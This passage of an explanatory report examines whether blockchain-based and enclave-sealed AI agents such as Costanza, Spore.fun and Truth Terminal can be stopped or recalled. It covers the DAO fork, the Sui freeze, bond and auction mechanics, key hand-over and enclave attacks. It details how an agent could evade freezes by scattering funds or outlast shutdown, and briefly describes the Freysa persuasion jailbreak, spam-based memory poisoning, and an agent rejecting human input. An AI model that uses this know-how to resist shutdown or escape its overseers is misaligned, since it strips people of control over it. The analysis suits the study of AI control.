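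The judges ruled narrowly, without deciding whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the government can sanction or whether it has an "interest" in the contracts. They also distinguished these contracts from ones that someone can still update, which developers could disconnect to comply with sanctions. OFAC therefore keeps its authority over developers who hold an admin key, but may lose its authority over their contract if they discard the key. This gives developers a legal reason to build software that nobody can stop, although some newer laws require certain contracts to have a stop function. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of uncontrollable technology and left them to Congress.

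His reasoning would still hold if he corrected what he said about the validators. Together they could halt a contract by rejecting its transactions, but thousands of strangers who might someday agree to do that don't own the contract in any ordinary sense. A program can therefore have no legal owner even if it can be stopped in practice.

#### After the sanctions

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the blacklist on 21 March 2025. The following month, the Texas court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

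Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the developers. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. The following month, he asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Governments may deter others by punishing developers for what they built or for the parts they kept running, but these developers can no longer turn off the pools, even if ordered to.

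The pools are still in use. In November 2026, Barrington reported in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* that a thief had begun moving tens of millions of dollars through the mixer after two months of inactivity.

Immutability also prevents repairs. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported on 6 December that a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe, but it urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The developers of an ordinary program would replace the weak component, but in 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the key they would need to do that. If an attacker empties the pools, the contracts will keep running and accepting deposits.

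### The DAO

A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, is a group that manages shared money through smart contracts, usually by voting. The first famous one, called The DAO, was an investment fund. In May 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million and roughly a seventh of all ether in existence. The promise on Ethereum's website at the time was that applications would run exactly as programmed, with no possibility of interference by third parties.

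On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code that let The DAO's investors leave with their share. The contract sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker's own contract responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed, and drained about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million.

The investors could not intervene quickly, because a proposal to move the fund to a new contract required at least two weeks of debate before it could pass. The thief also had to wait, because the flaw only allowed transfers into an offshoot of The DAO with the same rules, which kept the ether there for several weeks. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety before anyone else could steal it.

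#### The first attempt at an override

At the time, Ethereum relied on *miners*, who competed to add blocks by doing large amounts of computation. The first plan was for miners to ignore any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its offshoots. Many had already signaled their support when, in late June, researchers found a problem that led the developers to drop the plan. A smart contract can call other contracts, so a miner often has to run a transaction to find out whether it touches a banned contract. An attacker could flood miners with transactions that ran long computations and then touched The DAO. The miners would run the computations, discard the transactions and collect no fee.

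This difficulty applies to any attempt to ban a contract by filtering transactions. Banning an ordinary account is easier because the sender is visible before the transaction runs.

#### The fork

The second plan was to change the balances directly. Developers wrote a new version of the Ethereum software with a one-time instruction to move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots into a refund contract at block 1,920,000. The transfer would not need a signature from whoever controlled the ether. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether.

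Ether holders could vote on the change online, with votes weighted by the amount of ether they held. About 87 percent of the vote was in favor, but turnout was only 5.5 percent of all ether, and a quarter of the votes in favor came from a single address. The vote was not binding, and each miner, exchange and user decided whether to install the new software.

Most of them did, and the change took effect on 20 July 2016, 33 days after the theft. The new software moved the money by adding an exception to the rules. The theft and every other transaction from those weeks are still in the record, so the common description of the change as rewriting Ethereum's history is slightly misleading.

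A single party can almost never reverse a blockchain transaction. Marino and Juels write that nobody can, but in The DAO's case, enough people agreed to reverse the effect of a theft and empty a contract that had no admin key.

#### Ethereum Classic

Some miners and users rejected the change because they thought a blockchain was worthless if a majority could take money from an account whenever it disapproved of the owner. They kept running the old software, and their version became known as Ethereum Classic. Both branches survived, unlike in Bitcoin's accidental split in 2013, when everyone soon returned to a single branch. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on each branch, and within days a large exchange was trading the Classic version.

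On Ethereum Classic, The DAO's contract remained and the thief kept the stolen coins, which were worth much less than ether but still valuable. Because this copy kept running, nobody halted The DAO in the strict sense. Its investors recovered their money only on the main chain.

An agent in a smart contract could survive a fork in the same way. The fork might remove it from the main chain, but it would continue on any branch where people still ran the old rules. How much it could do there would depend on whether anyone valued that branch's currency. A small branch is also easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of Ethereum Classic's mining power several times and rewrote recent transactions.

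### The Sui freeze

Validators on Sui, a newer blockchain, acted much faster in 2025. On 22 May, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and took about $223 million. Cetus paused its own contracts, but only after the attacker had taken the money. The attacker moved around $60 million to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators began ignoring all transactions from the attacker's two accounts, which still held about $162 million.

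They needed no new software for this, because each validator already had a configurable list of accounts to refuse. Blocking a transaction is also easier on Sui than on Ethereum. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so those with just over a third can block it by withholding approval. On Ethereum, one willing validator in a hundred is enough to get a transaction through eventually, unless the others reject its blocks.

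The freeze kept the thief from using the money but did not return it. To recover it, the validators voted on a software upgrade that would let a designated address move the funds without the thief's signature. Validators with about 90 percent of the stake voted in favor within a week. The money went to an account that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company controlled jointly. The validators could not recover the $60 million on Ethereum. No significant dissenting chain emerged, but critics objected that about a hundred validators could take anyone's money in the same way.

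### When a collective override is available

Sui's validators and Ethereum's community have both shown that they can override an account or a contract. But Ethereum's community has also declined to do so in cases that looked similar to The DAO. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended on, permanently locking the ether in them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, most of it in ether.

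| Case | What was at stake | Could the money move before an override? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether stolen, about 4 percent of the supply | Not for several weeks | Fork returned the money |
| Parity wallets, 2017 | About 514,000 ether locked, 0.5 percent of the supply | No | Proposal to restore access failed |
| Bybit, 2025 | About 400,000 ether stolen, 0.3 percent of the supply | Yes, immediately | Developers rejected a reversal |
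| Cetus, 2025 | About $223 million stolen | Partly | Validators froze and recovered about $162 million |

Intervening in a contract is harder when more people have to agree to it. In 2016, a handful of mining pools produced most of Ethereum's blocks, and most of the developers knew one another. In 2025, Sui had about a hundred validators and a foundation that could contact them, while Ethereum had around a million validators. Ethereum's count overstates the difficulty of getting agreement, because one company can run many thousands of validators and a few large staking services control much of the total. But Ethereum still has many more independent operators than Sui, and they live under many different governments.

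Whether the community forks to reverse a loss seems to depend more on the share of its members who feel threatened than on the dollar amount. The DAO held so much ether that a large part of the community had lost money or feared what the thief might do with it. Bybit lost about thirty times as much in dollars, and no fork followed. Parity is the most informative comparison because a rescue would have been technically simple, with no thief who might move the funds first and no one else's money involved. But the loss was a much smaller share of the supply and fell on fewer people, and opponents feared a precedent and another split.

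People had time to argue about The DAO because its rules happened to hold the stolen ether in place. The Bybit hackers, by contrast, began spreading their ether over many accounts almost at once. A freeze like Sui's can work within hours, but only if validators have a tool ready and know which accounts to block. An agent that expected a freeze could divide its money among thousands of accounts, or move it to another blockchain, long before people agreed on a response.

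The DAO fork barely affected other users because the stolen ether sat in a few identifiable contracts. Reversing the Bybit theft after the ether had moved on would have meant undoing trades and loans by uninvolved people. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's core developers, cited this harm and the speed at which the money had moved as reasons to reject the idea. Tornado Cash poses a similar problem. Its pools mix thieves' deposits with everyone else's, so validators who blocked the pools would trap all the deposits.

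## Costanza, an agent its maker cannot turn off

Tornado Cash and The DAO followed fixed rules, but in 2026 the developer Andrew Russell put a language model in charge of a smart contract that manages money for charity. He named the agent Costanza and announced it on the forum Hacker News as an AI agent that can't be turned off. According to AInauten's *Show HN*, a summary of the announcement with brief commentary, Costanza can do one of four things in each cycle: donate, invest, adjust its referral commissions, or do nothing.

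Russell describes Costanza as an agent that runs as a smart contract, but the contract holds only its money and rules. The model has 70 billion parameters, far too many to run affordably on a blockchain, so the contract has to pay someone every day to run the model on an ordinary computer. Nobody can remove the contract by unplugging a server, but several companies could prevent the daily run.

### The daily cycle

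1. The contract offers a bounty for one run of the model.
2. People with suitable machines compete for the job in a *reverse auction*. Each states a price, and the lowest bid wins.
3. The winner has a bond at stake, a deposit that the contract keeps if no valid result arrives.
4. The winner runs the model, Hermes 4 70B, in a secure enclave. This takes an Intel processor with TDX, a feature that seals off an entire virtual machine, and an Nvidia graphics processor with a similar protection.
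5. The winner sends the model's decision to the contract, along with the hardware's attestation.
6. The contract checks the attestation. If it is valid, the contract carries out the decision and pays the winner.

The attestation lets the contract hire strangers. Without it, a winner could skip the model and submit whatever decision suited them. Hermes 4 70B has open weights, so no model company can cut the agent off. Any machine of the right type can do the work, so if one winner disappears, someone else can win the next day.

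Costanza's enclave has much less to protect than those of the sealed agents described earlier, which hold the agents' private keys. As Marino and Juels explain, a smart contract can hold its own balance and send money when someone calls one of its functions. Costanza's money therefore doesn't need a private key that could leak. Someone who broke into the enclave could forge the day's decision, but it would still have to be one of the four permitted actions.

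Attestation shows which program produced an answer but not, by itself, how many times the program ran. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a winner who disliked the first answer might run the model again and submit the second. A design can prevent this by fixing the random numbers before the run. A winner can also block the day's decision by submitting nothing and forfeiting the bond, which is harder to prevent.

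### Running out of money

Someone paid once to put Costanza's contract on the blockchain, and it stays there whether or not anyone uses it. Unlike an agent on a rented server, Costanza has no recurring hosting bill.

If the contract can no longer offer a bounty that covers the cost of a run, nobody has a financial reason to bid, and the agent stops acting. But its code and remaining money stay in place, and anyone can restart it with a donation that pays for another run. A supporter could also keep the agent running when it has hardly any money by bidding almost nothing and paying for the machine privately.

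Cutting off donations is therefore a weak way to halt Costanza. Its opponents would have to persuade every potential donor to stay away, and a single donation could restart it years later. A long dormancy could still end Costanza permanently, because the contract would survive but the machines it accepts might no longer exist.

### What it costs to block the agent

Someone acting alone can silence Costanza by bidding less than everyone else in the auction, winning, and submitting nothing. The blocker never rents a machine, so even with a bid near zero they lose only the bond.

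Russell's answer is to raise the bond by 10 percent after each missed day. If each increase builds on the previous one, a blocker who starts with a bond of *b* and blocks *n* days in a row forfeits

*b* × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

The table gives the results in multiples of the starting bond, assuming that the bond has no ceiling.

| Days blocked in a row | Bond required for the next day | Total forfeited |
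|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 17 | 164 |
| 60 | 304 | 3,035 |
| 90 | 5,313 | 53,120 |

If the starting bond were $10, a blocker would lose about $1,600 in the first month and more than $500,000 in three months. A budget of a thousand starting bonds would keep the agent silent for about 48 days, and a budget a thousand times larger would keep it silent for only about 121.

These totals depend heavily on the exact rule. If each miss added only 10 percent of the original bond, 90 days would cost about 490 starting bonds instead of 53,120. A ceiling on the bond would also help the blocker, because every day after the bond reached it would cost the same. If the bond fell back to its starting size after a successful day, someone could block six days, allow the seventh, and repeat this indefinitely for fewer than eight starting bonds a week. Costanza would still act once a week, which may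 be enough for a charity.

The rising bond also burdens honest runners, who have to put up the same deposit. After 30 missed days, a hobbyist would need 17 times the original amount to take part, and would lose it if the machine crashed. A wealthy blocker might only have to push the bond above what any honest runner wants to risk, rather than outspend the agent forever.

Even so, blocking the daily run through the auction for a long time is expensive. Only Russell and particular companies have cheaper ways to stop it.

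### The machines that the contract accepts

Russell has disclosed several reasons to doubt that Costanza is unstoppable. The most serious is that the contract accepts results from only one approved setup, on Google Cloud. Anyone can enter the auction, but every winner has to use Google's machines.

Because TDX seals an entire virtual machine, the fingerprint in the attestation can cover the firmware as well as the agent's own program. Google supplies this firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. If Google replaces it, new machines may produce a different fingerprint, in which case the contract will reject their results. Russell acknowledges that such a change could end the agent. Google could cause this unintentionally, without even knowing that Costanza exists. It could also stop the agent on purpose by withdrawing the machines, although other customers who rent them would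 object.

The obvious remedy is for Russell to approve further setups. He could add a new version of Google's firmware, or add machines from a second cloud company so that no single host could stop the agent. But this remedy depends on him, and if a firmware change shut out every existing machine, he could leave Costanza halted by doing nothing.

His power might go further than that. If he can approve a new fingerprint for the whole machine, the attestation itself wouldn't prevent him from approving the fingerprint of a machine with a different model or different instructions. This unilateral override would let him influence what the agent does with its money, though he still couldn't turn it off. Restricting him to new firmware for the same program would solve this problem, but the contract would need a way to distinguish firmware changes from changes to the model or instructions.

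If he gave up the power altogether, nobody could use it to steer the agent or to rescue the agent after a firmware change. Tornado Cash's developers gave up their control too, but their contracts need no outside hardware and have kept running. Costanza needs approved hardware every day and would probably not last as long.

The part of the system that checks attestations, the *verifier*, also needs maintenance. Intel publishes signed information about which versions of its processors and security patches it considers trustworthy, and revises it when researchers find flaws. A verifier with outdated information might reject honest runners or keep accepting machines that an attacker knows how to break into. Somebody has to supply the updates for as long as the agent is supposed to run.

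The whole chain depends on Intel's signature. If Intel stopped vouching for the processors that Costanza uses, no runner could produce a valid attestation. Intel could hardly do this just to stop a charity agent, because it would disrupt all its other TDX customers. It would more likely do so because of a serious hardware flaw or because it had ended the product line. Approving a second setup that uses another manufacturer's chips would remove this dependence, if the contract could verify those chips too.

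### Who controls Base

Russell launched Costanza on Base, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Base is a *rollup*, a blockchain that processes transactions separately from Ethereum and then posts the data there, where anyone can check it. This is much cheaper than using Ethereum directly. On Base, a single operator, the *sequencer*, orders transactions and produces every block, instead of a large group of validators taking turns.

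The Defiant notes that when the sequencer fails, the chain stops advancing, although users' funds remain intact. The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) reports that an invalid block stalled the sequencer on 25 June 2026 and stopped the chain for about two hours. A similar fault stopped it for less than an hour the next day. An agent that acts once a day can usually tolerate such a stoppage, unless it comes just before a deadline.

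#### Delaying the agent's transactions

Base's *Terms of Service* also let Coinbase deliberately bar wallet addresses from the sequencer at its sole discretion. Coinbase has published neutrality principles, which Unchained describes as an attempt to make Base operate as a decentralized network despite its corporate origin. These principles make arbitrary exclusion less likely, but they would do little to protect an agent if a court ordered Coinbase to block it.

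Barring wallets would do little by itself, because a runner can create new ones for free. Coinbase would have to reject every transaction that reaches Costanza's contract, including those that pass through other contracts first. Ethereum's miners faced the same filtering problem with The DAO.

If the sequencer ignores a runner's transaction, the runner can also submit it to a contract on Ethereum. Base's *Derivation*, the specification for how the chain is built, requires every Base node to include these submissions, even if the sequencer sends no data. The delay depends on what the sequencer does in the meantime.

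- If it keeps operating, it can put off a forced transaction for only about 30 minutes. After that, the rules allow it to produce only empty blocks until it catches up with Ethereum, so it could not go on serving everyone else.
- If it stops entirely, the transaction may take up to 12 hours. Optimism, whose software Base was built on, calls this period the sequencing window.

Coinbase can therefore delay Costanza alone by about half an hour, or delay everyone on Base by up to half a day. The longer delay could ruin a daily cycle, because a runner has to place a bid and later submit a result, and two forced transactions might take a full day. *Unstoppable Sequencing*, a proposal for keeping rollups running without their usual sequencer, points out that forced transactions also cost orders of magnitude more than normal ones. Runners who expected to need them would ask for a larger bounty.

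Exclusion can also penalize honest runners. If a winner does the work but the result arrives late, the contract can register only that it received nothing valid in time. The winner then forfeits the bond, and the next day's bond is higher. Coinbase would lose nothing of its own by excluding the result, unlike someone who blocks the agent through the auction.

#### Changing the rules of the chain

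The people who control Base's upgrades have a more drastic power. In October 2026, *Base Chain*, a profile by the rollup monitoring group L2BEAT, explained that two parties must approve every upgrade to Base's contracts on Ethereum. One is a group of six signers at Coinbase, three of whom must agree. The other is a Security Council of 11 members, eight of whom must agree. Base counts Coinbase as one entity and describes this as approval by nine out of 12.

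These contracts determine which version of Base's rules Ethereum recognizes. Together, Coinbase and the council could adopt a version with a special exception that deletes Costanza's code or moves its money, much as the DAO fork did. They could act much faster than the DAO fork, since L2BEAT found no mandatory delay between approval and execution. The council approved one upgrade on 22 June 2026, Coinbase approved it the next day, and it took effect 43 minutes later. People who run Base's software would also have to install the new rules, but they do this routinely, since Base aims for six major upgrades a year.

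Those who disagreed could keep using the old rules, as Ethereum Classic's supporters did, but they would have a harder time. Ether on Base is a claim on ether held by a contract on Ethereum, and that contract would accept withdrawals only from the new version. Costanza would still exist on the old version, but no deposit would back its ether.

Base says its arrangement leaves "no single point of failure". This fairly describes the upgrade process, in which neither Coinbase nor the council can act alone, but not the sequencer. The council's independence is also debatable. According to L2BEAT, five of its six member organizations are projects in Base's ecosystem, two of its individual members used to contribute to Coinbase or Base, and only Coinbase can propose an upgrade.

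According to L2BEAT, human users who distrust these people can withdraw their own money to Ethereum, even if Base's operators are malicious and the council has disappeared. Costanza cannot protect itself this way. Its restriction to four actions makes it safer, but none of the four lets it move to another blockchain.

Coinbase and the council have little reason to remove a small charity agent, and doing so would alarm everyone else who keeps money on Base. But they are few, mostly publicly named, and have an established procedure for acting together. Costanza is unrecallable only in the weak sense with respect to its blockchain, and not even in that sense with respect to Google.

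### Limiting the agent's actions in advance

Russell compensated for making the agent hard to stop by allowing it very few actions. It cannot hire people, rent servers, write software for itself or send money in ways the contract doesn't provide for. These limits are in the contract's code, which has no function for carrying out a fifth action. If they were only instructions in the model's prompt, someone could find wording that gets around them.

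Restricting the agent to permitted actions protects against several kinds of failure. The model may reason badly, a stranger may manipulate it, an attacker may break the enclave and forge its answer, or Russell may approve a setup he should have rejected. In each case, the agent can still only make a poor choice among those actions, and the people most likely to lose money are those who gave it to the agent. An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act. It also gives its holder a power that a thief could steal or a government could demand.

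An agent that can take only a few actions can still be harmful. Tornado Cash's pools only take deposits and pay them out, yet they are useful to money launderers. The risk depends largely on how narrowly the contract defines each action. An agent that can "donate" to any address can pay anyone for anything. Limiting donations to a few fixed charities makes the agent much safer, but then nobody can remove a charity that turns out to be fraudulent unless someone keeps the power to edit the list. The definition of "invest" matters too, because an investment may pass through other contracts that their developers can still change.

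The designer also has to get the limits right before launch. The DAO had only a few functions too, and a single flaw in them let a thief steal from it. An ordinary company can add a restriction after an agent first causes trouble, but if nobody can change the contract, the restriction can only go into the next one. An off switch is most valuable against harms that nobody anticipated, which a list of limits written in advance is least likely to cover.

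The approach works for Costanza because a designer can write down everything a charity fund needs to do. It would be much harder to use for an agent that writes code, browses the web or negotiates with people. Sending a message is a single action, but its consequences depend on the content and the recipient. Even with a strict spending limit, such an agent could do harm while spending very little.

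Russell's restrictions also apply only to Russell's contract. Someone could copy the design and allow the agent a longer list of actions, and the bounty, auction and bond would work the same way. AInauten calls Costanza a valuable reference pattern but warns that such agents could quickly become dangerous once someone changes the rules.

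## Spore.fun and agents sealed in secure hardware

Costanza's enclave holds no private key, because a smart contract keeps the money. On Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, each agent has ordinary accounts on a blockchain and on the social network X, and it is not limited to a few actions written into a contract. The keys and passwords exist only inside an enclave, so whoever launched the agent is supposed to be unable to take its money or post in its name.

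Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network built Spore.fun and promoted it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Phala provides enclave hosting and also developed Dstack. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed Spore.fun for four months. They collected more than 17,000 posts by the first agent, nearly all of them replies to other users. They also traced blockchain transactions and interviewed two of the core developers.

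### Agents that live on meme coins

Each agent is a language model running in Eliza, an open-source agent framework, with a settings file that the developers call its genome. The settings include how often the agent posts.

1. The agent issues a *meme coin*, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, on the Solana blockchain.
2. It creates its X credentials inside the enclave and posts to attract buyers.
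3. It pays Phala for its enclave out of its own funds.
4. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may launch successors with randomly altered settings. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), it may launch two, and people who hold its token vote on what they will be like.
5. If the token misses the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

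The valuation is the token's current price multiplied by the total supply, so it can reach $500,000 even when buyers have spent far less.

The first agent produced two successors, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of 14. By 18 May 2025 only the first was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

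Hu and Rong attribute the decline to outside pressures, including a slump in the meme coin market, but don't give a cause for each agent. Another pressure came from *snipers*, automated traders that watched the wallets funding new launches and bought up each token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which presumably means an early round of launches, since the first agent survived.

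The developers responded with patches. With the first patch, an agent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had touched least, but buyers of the other six complained of being cheated. With the next, the agent launched candidates at random times, dropped any that attracted suspicious buying, and announced a token only when its buyers looked genuine. Hu and Rong describe this as an evolutionary arms race. But people wrote the defenses, and Hu and Rong also ask whether agents that need so much help are evolving in the wild or in a "digital terrarium".

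Hu and Rong give more weight to an episode involving Adam and Eve, two agents that had started with identical settings. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute traits to their successors, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this emergent self-determination and attribute it to the agents' different memories. Memory may explain the difference, but language models often answer the same question differently by chance, and one pair of answers cannot rule this out. Tong then issued a memo that set different rules for the two lines based on these answers.

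Each agent stored the messages it received and drew on them later, so strangers could also change its behavior by repeating something often enough. One developer told Hu and colleagues that users had spammed an agent about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned that token.

### Who could have stopped them

In their later paper *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong call Spore.fun a "near-maximally sovereign configuration" and write that even its developers cannot terminate the agents or access their keys. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) also cites Spore.fun as a working example of agents that no human can stop.

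The earlier case study contradicts this. According to Hu and Rong, the developers had a "killswitch" that could terminate any agent at will. The developer who spoke to Hu and colleagues described only a rule by which the server automatically stops running an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. Even so, people at Phala wrote that rule, and Phala says its own servers host the agents. Spore.fun's launcher and host were therefore largely the same organization, which could halt the agents on its own. The claim about the keys is more plausible, but it concerns retrieving the agents, not halting them.

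X had less power over the agents. It limits every account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and has prohibited "inauthentic" accounts since April 2025. Suspending an agent's account would leave its wallet intact but cut it off from the people who buy its token. The agent could then pay for itself only as long as its savings and any other income allowed.

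### How a sealed key shuts out the launcher

The agent's program generates its private key inside the enclave, as the Bitcoin Wiki's entry proposed, so that the launcher does not have a copy. Zhou and colleagues explain that outsiders can check this because the program asks the processor for an attestation, a signed statement that includes the matching public key and ties it to a particular program. If the published source code has no function for revealing the private key, the launcher never had it and cannot request it from the program.

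Social media accounts are harder, because a person usually has to open one first. In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, Nous Research, an AI developer, presented an agent called TEE_HEE that had provably exclusive ownership of its X account. A program in the enclave has to replace the password with one that only it can access, and take over the email address connected to the account so that the launcher can't request a password reset. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that TEE_HEE's design included a timed release of the credentials. The developers could not act as the agent during the experiment, but they would get the account back afterwards. The agent's ownership excludes only the launcher, since X can still suspend the account or reset the password.

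The guarantee also depends on people reading the code. An attestation is informative only if outsiders can match its fingerprint to the published source code. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone be able to rebuild the program from its source and get the same fingerprint, or that the program be built inside an enclave. Neither method reveals an unnoticed back door in the published code.

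### Moving an agent to another machine

Dstack's separate key servers let an agent outlive the machine it runs on, because they can derive its keys again. *PASS* (2026), a paper on access to cryptocurrency wallets, gives the formula as

key = HMAC(root key, program's identifier),

where HMAC is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same inputs but cannot be run backward to find the root key.

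After a host disappears, somebody starts the agent's program in an enclave on another machine. The new enclave sends its attestation to the key servers, which check on a blockchain whether this program may have the key. If so, they derive the same key as before. The program can then decrypt the agent's last backup and use its old wallet. A host could try to give the program an outdated backup, perhaps from before the agent spent some money or learned of a fraud. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues suggest storing the data with a counter that only goes up.

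This also means that two machines can run the same agent with the same wallet at once. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage, because attackers then have to disable several machines. But it is also harder to confirm that every copy has stopped. A developer told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent "has been irreversibly shut down and won't re-spin up."

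### Who controls the hand-over

In the version of Dstack that splits the root key among *n* servers, any *t* of them can together derive an agent's key. It would therefore take *t* servers to leak the key, and *n* − *t* + 1 to block a hand-over by refusing to help. With ten servers and a threshold of seven, seven could leak the key and four could block a hand-over. If the threshold were three, three could leak it, but blocking a hand-over would take eight. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of servers, making the key harder to leak also makes the agent easier to stop. The servers run in enclaves too, so their operators can switch them off but would have to break the hardware to leak anything.

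The key servers follow rules set in two smart contracts. One belongs to the individual program and lists its permitted versions and machines. The other covers the whole system, and Zhou and colleagues write that it controls each program's "complete lifecycle", because a program that gets no key cannot read its own data. The people who control these contracts cannot stop a copy that is already running, since it has the key in memory. The host can cut the power, but that stops the agent only until someone finds another machine. If the people who control the contracts also withhold the key, the agent cannot resume anywhere and the shutdown is permanent.

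The people who govern the agent's own contract can also take the agent back. In Dstack's upgrade procedure, developers register the fingerprint of a new version, the designated people sign, and the key servers then give the new version the agent's secrets. The hardware doesn't prevent the new version from sending all the agent's money to the launcher. A launcher can give up this power, but then, as with Tornado Cash, nobody can fix a flaw.

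Dstack allows the root key to be replaced if someone may have stolen it, and this creates another risk for the agent. Both the old and new keys work during a transition period, while programs re-encrypt their data. An agent that was offline for the whole period would be unable to read its memory when it came back online.

The key servers trust signatures from Intel and AMD. Neither company can look into an enclave remotely, but if one vouched for a fake enclave, by choice or under government pressure, it could obtain an agent's key. Dstack can run the same program on chips from different makers, so no single company can end an agent by withdrawing support. But supporting more makers also means more companies whose false signatures the key servers would accept.

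### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

Everything so far assumes that enclaves keep their secrets. In 2025, researchers published three attacks by people who have physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Affected enclaves | What the researchers showed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, older memory | The machine's owner can tamper with protected data | Under $50 |
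| WireTap | Intel SGX, older memory | The owner can extract the key that signs attestations | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, current memory | The owner can forge attestations on up-to-date machines | About $1,000 |

The costs of the first two come from The Hacker News (2025), which quotes the researchers as saying that enclaves of both types "are easy to break" this way. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key in 45 minutes. They used it to obtain encryption keys for Phala's and Secret Network's private smart contracts and could then decrypt contract data across each network, not just on the machine they had opened.

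TEE.fail matters more for recent agents because it affects Intel TDX, which TEE_HEE used and Costanza relies on. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, on which a sealed language model would run. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the team forged an attestation with nonsensical fingerprints, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

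Forged attestations are a serious problem for a system like Dstack. Zhou and colleagues write that their key servers rely on enclaves only to establish which program is running, and not for the security of the keys in general. A forged attestation misrepresents which program is running, so someone who could forge one might pose as a new home for the agent and request its key from the key servers, without touching the machine it runs on. A list of approved machines makes this harder, provided that someone decides which machines belong on it. Replacing the keys afterwards helps only if someone notices the theft, and Zhou and colleagues concede that detecting such break-ins remains a fundamental challenge.

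#### The vendors' replies

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware, and considers waiting for one unrealistic.

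The hosting companies replied that strangers cannot physically access their machines. Phala (2025) said that its cloud customers "remain fully protected", while acknowledging that attestation alone does not prove where a program runs. Secret Labs, which develops Secret Network, said that its servers for sealed programs are in certified data centers that control who enters. These controls are a reasonable defense against outsiders but not against the host. Flashbots, a research company that works on Ethereum, explains that an operator could produce a valid attestation from a server in a basement.

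Attackers may not always need physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan, using only software.

#### Known hosts or anonymous ones

Secret Labs, Phala and several other companies responded by founding the Proof of Cloud consortium. Flashbots says the approach admits any machine that can be proven to be in an approved data center. The forum post quotes a similar recommendation from research on these attacks, that networks should not let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes, and notes that this is effectively an argument against permissionless enclaves.

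An anonymous host is hard for a court to find, but it may break the hardware's seal and take the agent's money. Running the agent in an approved data center reduces that risk, but the data center has an address, a license and a legal department, and will switch off a machine when ordered to. For someone who wants an agent that no one can recall, that is nearly as bad as the risk of theft. Whoever approves the data centers also gains influence over where agents can run.

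The attacks might also let authorities who gained control of a host's machine recover the agent's key and move the agent's money to their own account. A launcher who secretly owned the agent's host could do the same, so sealing the key keeps the launcher out only if the launcher does not also have the machine.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Two better-known agents had less protection. One was Truth Terminal, which the artist and AI researcher Andy Ayrey introduced in June 2024. It posted provocative and absurd messages on X and persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a meme coin called GOAT in its honor, and the coin reached a valuation of about $1 billion in late 2024. X could have silenced Truth Terminal at any time by suspending its account. Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, with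 trustees to guide its development. He could do this only because the assets were his to transfer, so the agent remained under his control despite its fame and wealth.

Freysa was a game in which people paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize pool and had instructions never to release it. Hu and Rong write that people could override its decisions only by persuading it. In November 2024 the 482nd message succeeded, and its sender won about $47,000. Hu and Rong conclude that an agent can be sovereign over one narrow matter. But the winner was a stranger with no key, official role or special access. Strangers have some chance of redirecting any agent that reads messages from the public, as the spam about Betty's token also showed. Persuasion is too unreliable to serve as an off switch, and it is more useful to thieves than to anyone trying to prevent harm.

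### Why people build such agents

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed decentralized agents and analyzed ten public talks and panels. They found interviewees by contacting known developers and asking them for more names, so the study is better evidence of enthusiasts' reasons for deploying agents than of public opinion.

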